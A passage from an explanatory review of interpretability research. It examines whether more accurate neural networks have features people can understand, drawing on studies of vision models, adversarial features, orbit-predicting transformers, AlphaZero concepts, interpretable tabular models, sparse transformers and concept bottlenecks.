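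Participants could still use the weakly activating images. If these all showed corn, and one of the two new images also showed corn, the other was probably the correct choice. A participant could therefore answer correctly without any idea what the unit responds to.

How much this helps depends on the model, which makes the original scores hard to compare. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its new guessing baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. As a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the two are nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. Given the control, differences of a few points mean little and don't establish which of these models is more interpretable.

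### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-image task with their tests in which participants point to where a feature responds (localisability) and describe it (semanticity). Participants can't answer either test by ruling out a wrong option. The researchers applied both tests to sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons, choosing the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it responded in those photographs.

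In the localisability test, a click on a new image scores 0.5 where the activation equals the image's average and 1 where it is strongest. Between those points, the score rises linearly with the activation's percentile rank in the image. If the average activation is at the 70th percentile and someone clicks on a spot at the 91st, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (91 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 0.85.

Semanticity has two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a person's description of a feature matches the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active, as scored by a separate vision-language model. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

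The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B learned from human labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The table gives localisability out of 100.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisability | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
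| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |

ViT-B did better than all four models trained without labels, which are similar in size. The result doesn't seem to be due to the fact that sparse autoencoders can find different features on different runs. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model and left out features that did not reappear, no localisability score changed by more than 3.3 points.

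The choice of heatmap matters more. Rescoring the same clicks with another method of locating a feature's activity still put ViT-B first, but with 73.8 against 72.4 for DINOv3. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP, while DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom. These last two were therefore probably harder to understand than ViT-B, but it is less certain that supervised models are more interpretable in general.

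The labels may also explain ViT-B's lead, since they make a network more likely to learn features for the objects that people name. Many of those features probably respond to the main object in the picture, so a participant could score well by clicking on it, without understanding the feature. Running the earlier control on this test, with uninformative photographs and heatmaps, would show how well participants can score that way.

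### Six models and many correlations

Colin and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the more interpretable models. The table shows some of their correlations across the six.

| | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing images into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
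| Locality of activation | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match to people's coarse similarity judgments | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Match to people's fine similarity judgments | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

None of the correlations with task performance was statistically significant, and they conclude that capability and interpretability are uncorrelated. But six models provide only weak evidence for that conclusion, since a correlation across so few has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. For the −0.48 correlation between accuracy and localisability, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a severe trade-off and a moderate benefit. All six correlations with classification and region labelling are negative and about as strong as the −0.5 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models, so the two sets of results are compatible.

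The positive findings also call for some caution. Colin and colleagues calculated at least 27 correlations, and six passed the 5% threshold, though one or two could have done so by chance. The correlations with coarse similarity would narrowly miss significance under a stricter test for ranked data, which requires a correlation of about 0.89 for six models. A second set of coarse similarity judgments gave weaker correlations of 0.6 to 0.71, none of them significant.

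Locality has the strongest support. It measures how concentrated a feature's activity is, from 0 if it is spread evenly over the image to 1 if it is all in one pixel. It makes sense that a feature that responds to a turtle's head is easier to understand than one that responds faintly to the whole scene. The scoring method doesn't seem to explain this result. A completely random click would average 0.40 in the example above, not 0.5, and this average is lower when the activity is more concentrated, so the scoring, if anything, puts local features at a disadvantage.

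However, in the 2023 data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They compared single units, while Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models, and a property can distinguish models without distinguishing the units inside them. The two studies also used different tests. With six models, it's hard to separate the effect of locality from the effects of other differences between ViT-B and DINOv2.

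The result for coarse similarity is more relevant to shared concepts. Coarse judgments compare broad kinds, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, while fine ones compare similar things, such as two species of butterfly. If the finding holds up, people understand a model's features better when the model uses roughly the same broad categories as they do. Matching people's sense of fine visual detail doesn't appear to help.

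### A positive correlation without people

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, compared 14 image models and report that the more accurate ones were also more interpretable. To measure interpretability, they rewrote each model's representations as scores on a library of concepts, such as "lips and ears", and trained a classifier on those scores alone. They counted a model as more interpretable if it kept more of its original accuracy. They repeated this test with more and more of the weaker scores set to zero, and averaged the results.

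The correlation appeared with four kinds of concept library and on four sets of images. But no people took part in the test, which comes closer to measuring whether useful information can be recovered through named concepts. It may not measure even that, because the library of text concepts for ImageNet had 4,751 entries, more than the number of dimensions in the representations. That many scores can preserve all the information in a representation even if the concepts are meaningless, at least until most of the scores are set to zero. A comparison with random directions would show how much of the retained accuracy depends on the concepts.

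Within a single model, accuracy can be higher or lower on inputs that activate more interpretable neurons. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) matched neurons to logical combinations of labelled concepts. An image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated well-matched neurons, with a correlation of 0.31. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs. A neuron that people can easily describe may therefore contribute to the model's errors.

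### Better at predicting what?

Accuracy on ImageNet is a reasonable measure of prediction for a network trained to predict ImageNet labels, although log loss would be better because it also accounts for confidence. It is a poor measure for the other models, because the DINO models were trained without labels and CLIP was trained to match images with text. Colin and colleagues measured the accuracy of these models by training a linear classifier on top of each. A model might come very close to the lowest possible loss on its own task and still be mediocre at classifying ImageNet images. Comparing the training losses wouldn't help, since matching a caption and naming an object are different tasks with different lowest possible losses.

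A more informative comparison would keep the objective, data and architecture the same and vary only how well the network predicts. The two supervised models in the study by Colin and colleagues differ mainly in size, and the larger one had better localisability and agreement but about the same plausibility. This is slight evidence that better prediction helps interpretability when networks are trained to predict human labels, but it comes from only one pair of models.

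Zimmermann and colleagues came closer to such a test by following one ResNet-50 network through 100 passes over the ImageNet training images. Its average interpretability score rose steeply to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined as accuracy continued to improve. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, which makes a fish slightly more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. If so, learning to predict made the units more interpretable at first, but further improvement made them less so. This is only one network, though, and the score is automated and based on visual resemblance, so it would tend to be higher for a detector of blue than for a detector of fish.

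## What do useful predictive features look like when people cannot interpret them?

People can fail to understand a feature for several reasons, which a low interpretability score does not distinguish. They may not see the pattern the feature responds to, or may see it but have no word for it. The network may also be using a shortcut that works only on data like its training data. An ideal predictor would have some of these features too, while others come from the way a particular network learned.

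### Patterns that people do not notice

An image classifier can mistake a cat for a dog after a change to the photograph too slight for people to notice. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that they often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had previously explained them as accidents of limited training data or high-dimensional spaces.

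In their definitions, x is an image, y is its label (1 or −1), and f(x) is the strength of a pattern in the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A pattern is

- useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, where E is the average over all images
- robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over every change δ within a set limit

A useful pattern that isn't robust helps with ordinary images, but a small change can turn it into evidence for the wrong label.

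Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each photograph. Ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Given the animal, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed. An adversary moves both measurements by 0.2 towards the wrong animal.

| Measurements used | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
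|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 84% | 79% |
| Texture | 98% | 2% |
| Both, with the best weights | 99% | 8% |

The best predictor relies mainly on the texture, so a tiny change can fool it. People who can see only the ears would find its decisions hard to explain.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels looked wrong:

1. They took a training image, such as a cat, and picked a label at random, such as "ship".
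2. They changed the image slightly, until an ordinary classifier labelled it "ship".
3. They gave the image that label and trained a new network on the relabelled images.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same new label, so all the cat images might be labelled as ships. A network that learned to recognise cats by their visible shape would label ordinary cats as ships and do worse than chance. The network trained on these labels was still right 43.7% of the time. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one, compared with 96.6% with normal training.

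Different networks also tend to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the strictly relabelled images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples when trained normally.

Early replies narrowed the claim without overturning it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful patterns, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. Gabriel Goh found that visible patterns could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels, but they can't explain the accuracy in the stricter version of the experiment, where they point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to features sharing neurons. If that is right for some examples, those examples result from the network's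 limited size, and an ideal predictor would not have the same weakness.

People may be able to partly perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images. But they were choosing from a list of labels, which is easier than saying what the network had responded to.

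An optimal predictor must use such patterns when they are real, unless they add nothing to the other evidence. Its mistakes on altered images are a separate problem, because an adversary has changed how often the pattern occurs with each label. It is unclear how far the patterns hold beyond these collections of photographs, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Some of the patterns could be traces of how people gathered or processed the pictures, which would lower the loss on that data but be of little use elsewhere.

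### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the fact that its orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the two bodies,

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's law.

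A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is weak evidence of skill here, because repeating a planet's previous position would already give more than 0.998. But the network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a hundred steps.

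Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

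A search for a short formula will return one even if the predictions are mostly noise, and the noise will differ between samples, so the five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network had five laws of gravity. A more direct test used 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones.

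A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun may reveal little about the force between them, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the extra training, so that only the distance still varied. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and again the network did not recover the law.

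The format of the network's data may be part of the problem. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fitted a linear probe to the trained network's token vectors and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions poorly will have difficulty calculating distances, and therefore forces, although this network might represent positions well in a form that a linear probe misses.

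Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, representing coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. The concepts they could recover depended on how many positions the network took as input. The table gives the best R² that linear probes achieved across all layers.

| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
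|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

It makes sense that two positions lead to forces. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network needs the acceleration (the force per unit of mass) to bend the path. Two positions are enough for this because every sun in the simpler data had the same mass. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path. Its predictions were more accurate with 100 positions because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

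The better predictor in this experiment learned the concept of an ellipse rather than a force, although force would be more useful for other problems in physics. An ellipse is just as interpretable as a force, so Liu and colleagues did not find that better prediction made the learned concept less interpretable.

The failure to apply Newton's law appears only outside the training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the gravitational pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse that an ideal predictor could predict without using forces. If the planets in the data had noticeably disturbed each other, ellipses would not have been enough to predict their orbits.

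Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They trained five kinds of network on the game, and each network's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time. When they trained the networks on new tasks that depended on the board, the networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Treating those boards as the same doesn't hurt next-move prediction, although they may allow different moves later.

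The networks had still learned a lot about the board. After extra training to judge which player had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never been trained to predict moves. Probes of earlier Othello networks were also accurate. Together, these results suggest that a concept can be recoverable from a network without determining how the network generalizes from a few examples of a new task.

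### One skull, two networks

Errors on new tasks can reveal a shortcut, but a network could also have a tangled internal organisation without making any errors. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Plotting a single neuron's activity at every pixel also produces a picture, which lets people see what that neuron contributes.

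The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program made the next generation by randomly altering the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layers and activation functions as the original, to reproduce the skull. It started from random weights and trained for 100,000 steps with gradient descent, the standard method, and the picture it produced looks identical to the original.

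The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the other network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two halves match only at the output. Changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks the symmetry. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network moves only the stem, while the trained network changes the stem together with the body and colour.

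Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it makes them worse at learning and at producing new ideas.

The AlexNet experiment showed that rotating an organised layer can make its neurons look meaningless, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network only looked disorganised. They rewrote each layer using the directions in which its activity varied most, and altered many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. Networks with a more common activation function were disorganised too.

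The difference between the two skulls seems to come from how each network reached its solution. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Poor performance on new data does not explain the difference, since the training covered every pixel. The loss depends only on the picture, so it cannot favour either skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the related point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree about the effects of an intervention.

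Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy domain. Each network draws a single picture, and training supplies both halves, so the network gains little from learning symmetry. They raise the possibility, but did not test it, that a network that had to draw millions of skulls might do better by working out the common parts once.

The comparison is also weak because nobody trained the Picbreeder network to predict anything. People guided it by choosing pictures over many generations, and they may have favoured networks whose pictures changed in sensible ways. The skull network therefore shows that human guidance can produce interpretable units, but not that a different method of minimising a prediction loss would.

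For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. When the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 got both right, but it could have had either one general procedure for adding or separate procedures that covered more cases. In the skull example, both networks had the right output, whereas GPT-3 made mistakes. Those mistakes show that it fell short of good prediction, but not how a model that made no mistakes would be organised.

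Studies of internal mechanisms are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of an Othello network that found many narrow rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. Anyone who knows the game can understand that rule. But a network made of thousands of such rules would be hard to understand as a whole, and testing features one at a time would not reveal this.

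### Factors that are natural only to the data

Some features are accessible and organised but still hard to interpret. In *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, Whitney (2016) imagines a model of share prices. The best single factor for predicting them might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. People would find it easier to understand a model that kept the three separate, even if the combination was closer to how prices move.

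Suppose the predictable part of the price is opinion plus confidence minus the chance of a rate rise, and that these three quantities are independent and vary equally. Given this total, the separate values add nothing to the prediction. A system that can keep only one number should therefore keep the total, awkward as it is, because any one of the three quantities would account for only a third of the predictable variation. A system with room for three numbers could keep them separately and predict just as well.

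Whitney thinks people can usually interpret the factors behind images and sounds because they already separate the causes of what they see and hear. There is no reason to expect this in every domain. In another of Whitney's examples, each pixel in a video changes colour by an amount that depends on the number of letters in the Arabic name of the object shown there. A model that captured this structure would be exactly right, but most people would find a table of English names and colour changes easier to use.

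Both are thought experiments, so they don't show how common such factors are. An unfamiliar combination, like the one in the share-price example, might become easy to use if it proved useful often enough. Consumer confidence is itself a combination, calculated from answers to several survey questions, and economists now discuss it as if it were one thing.

### Teaching people new concepts

Chess provides a test of whether people can learn concepts that a machine found first. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a search through possible moves with a network that predicts which moves the search will favour and who will win. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from this network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

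They looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. A concept was a direction v in a layer's activations that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ is the activation at a step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same step of a worse line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality was the other way round. Among the directions that met these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which favours concepts that involve few units.

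The next two tests removed most of the candidates. In the first, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving a candidate concept. They trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it then chose the later version's moves more often in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second test kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

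Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

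In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the cover around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible in one continuation. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

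All four players improved, from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but without a comparison group we can't rule out that the second set of puzzles was easier, or that the players picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did include a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved more with examples of a concept than with random positions. Giving some grandmasters random positions to study would have provided the same check.

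It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with a mixture of strategy and tactics, which could describe a great deal of good chess. They point out that provoking a pawn weakness is not a new idea either. The novelty seemed to be in how AlphaZero combined such ideas and when it set aside the usual principles. The players made some progress in predicting when a concept applies, but the evidence that they could say what it stands for is weaker.

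AlphaZero had found good plans that people rarely considered, and a stronger player might well find them too. The gap in this case did not come from a flaw in optimal prediction or a failure outside the training data. A feature can therefore fail an interpretability test today and pass it after people have had a few lessons, at least if those people are among the best in the world and researchers have selected concepts that are easy to teach. Chess players can also see every piece on the board. Lessons would not help someone use a texture too faint to see, although an instrument that measured it might.

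## How much predictive accuracy does interpretability cost?

Schut and colleagues started with a network that already played well and tried to make its concepts understandable. Researchers can instead build a model that people can understand and measure how much worse it predicts. The drop in accuracy ranges from almost nothing on some spreadsheet data to a large amount in bird recognition.

### Many nearly equal models

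Very different models often predict the same data about equally well, a pattern the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. He also thought that accurate models usually have to be complicated. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. If many models are nearly optimal, some of them may be simple enough to understand.

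Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when this is true. They define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some class that satisfy

L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

where L is the loss on the training data and θ is how much extra loss one will accept. Suppose every complex model in the class has a simple one within a distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything within δ of that model, it must also contain a simple model. A larger set has more room for such regions, so it is more likely to include simple models.

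Noise tends to make the set larger. Suppose an ideal predictor would be right for only 70% of loan applicants, because luck decides the rest. A simpler model that gives the opposite answer for 5% of applicants is right for 30% of those, so its accuracy is only 2 points lower. If the outcomes were fully predictable, the same disagreements would lower accuracy by 5 points.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of predicting who will fail to repay a loan, using credit histories from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. Seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, had average accuracies between 70% and 74%. A decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, had only seven possible endpoints and was right about 72% of the time.

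These models relied on different information. Scrambling one variable, an external risk estimate, raised one model's loss by 18% and another's by only 1%. Someone who reads the decision tree therefore learns one good way to predict defaults, but not which variables every good predictor must use. Neural networks can likewise make nearly the same predictions from unrelated representations.

### Where the argument holds

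The best evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a variable. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular interpretable method for such data, learns a curve for each variable and terms for some pairs of variables, then sums the results. People can therefore plot every part of the model.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares EBMs with LightGBM, a less transparent method that combines many decision trees. It measures AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and EBMs averaged 0.9080. More compact models trailed the best methods by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a larger collection that included artificial data. On a set of regression problems, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models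 by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) even ranks EBMs above XGBoost, another method that combines many trees.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly searched for sparse models took much longer to train.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many variables. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up, and each switch is set independently, with equal chances of being up or down. Neither a single switch nor a pair gives any information about the lamp, so a model that adds up terms for single switches and pairs can't get its log loss below 1 bit. A person can still understand the rule immediately. The model loses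 accuracy because it is restricted to sums of these terms, which is only one way to make a model interpretable.

Tabular data also makes the problem easier because people have already chosen and named the variables. A model of loan defaults starts with quantities such as the number of recent credit enquiries, whereas an image classifier starts with pixels and has to form its own concepts. The results for tables show that people can often understand an accurate way of combining named quantities, but not that a system starting from raw data would form concepts people can name.

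Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also limits the claim to noisy problems. Image and language tasks with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, may have far fewer models of nearly equal accuracy. The argument doesn't rule out interpretable models for these tasks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes vision networks with interpretability constraints that were as accurate as unconstrained ones, but some of these constraints are much weaker than requiring every step to be understandable.

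In some projects, interpretability has improved accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

### Letting people choose among accurate models

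Most of these comparisons call a model interpretable because of its form, without testing whether people understand it. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used human performance to choose the model. They began with Bayes' rule,

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

In their version, the first factor on the right is high for any model above an accuracy threshold, so the choice among those models depends on the prior, P(model). They based the prior on how quickly people could work out the model's prediction for a given case.

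Testing hundreds of models on people would take too long, so they searched in stages:

1. They trained 500 decision trees on each dataset, with varied settings, and kept the sufficiently accurate ones.
2. They showed participants one tree and timed how long they took to find its prediction for several cases.
3. A statistical model used the results to estimate response times for similar trees, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
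4. They tested the tree that looked most promising, allowing for that uncertainty, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

Response times fell on both datasets tested with people. For predicting whether mushrooms were poisonous, the search selected a tree with few nodes and short paths. For predicting income from census data, it selected a tree that used few variables, so no single measure of simplicity would have selected both.

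The participants were machine-learning researchers, and an earlier trial with online workers had given results too variable to be useful. Speed is also an incomplete measure of understanding, since someone can follow the branches of a decision tree quickly without knowing why they make sense. More recently, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines how to choose the additive model that best suits each user from several with similar accuracy.

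The search results don't show exactly how much accuracy is lost, but the thresholds limit the loss. The best mushroom trees classified every validation example correctly, and the search accepted any tree that was right at least 95% of the time, so the loss was at most five percentage points. That is small for many purposes, but not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat.

### Transformers with few connections

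In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand by removing most of their connections. They trained small transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the fraction they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

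To see whether this helped, they looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, meaning neurons and similar units, that could still reach a target loss. It removed a node by freezing it at its average activation, so the node no longer responded to the input.

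The circuits in a sparse model had roughly 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model with a comparable loss on its training task. This kind of interpretability therefore doesn't have to make prediction worse if the network can be made larger. For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the layers wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because the few connections could go in more places.

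The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, so a dense model given the same computing power would predict much better. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

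A circuit can be small even if nobody can say what its neurons respond to. Gao and colleagues therefore examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these may not be typical.

One circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It detected opening brackets and averaged this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list was nested. If this explanation was right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake. Predicting a new error is much better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size is.

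### What single weights do

A neuron or weight with a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. The circuit for quotation marks used only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether one short description could explain what a weight does across all kinds of text.

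They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short computer programs to pick out those places, such as one that looked for the words "import" and "from" in Python code. To test a program, they restored the weight only in the places it picked out, and then only everywhere else. If the program was good, restoring the weight should recover most of the lost accuracy in the first case and little in the second. The program also had to pick out no more than half the text, because otherwise one that picked out all of it would pass.

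In the model by Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest test, which required consistent results on ten new samples of text. In two models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 0.4% passed.

Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to describe, although most of the remaining weights still fail the test. Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the sparse models always had higher rates. The two story models share an architecture but may not predict equally well, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy sparse training loses. A passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. No people took the test, but people could read the programs, most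 of which were a few lines long.

### Predicting through named concepts

A more direct approach requires a network to use concepts that people have chosen. A concept bottleneck model first turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a score for each named concept, such as "curved beak" or "red wing". It then predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can then read the reasons for a prediction and correct a score that looks wrong.

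The lowest possible cost of this restriction follows from the definitions of entropy and mutual information. If X is the image, C the true values of the concepts, which the image determines, and Y the species, then the increase in the lowest attainable log loss is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | C)

The right-hand side is the information that the image still gives about the species once the concepts are known. The bottleneck does not reduce predictive accuracy if the species and the image are conditionally independent given the concepts. In practice, the list of concepts usually leaves out some information about the species.

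In a hypothetical example, an ideal predictor can always tell apart photographs of three equally common birds, the curlew, the ibis and the heron. The only named concept is "curved beak", which applies to curlews and ibises but not herons. A model that uses only this concept can identify every heron but does no better than chance at telling curlews from ibises. It is right two-thirds of the time, with an average log loss of 2/3 of a bit.

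### Leakage

Training can avoid most of that loss by hiding extra information in the concept score. This is called leakage.

| | Curlew | Ibis | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved beak? | yes | yes | no |
| Score without leakage | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Score with leakage | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

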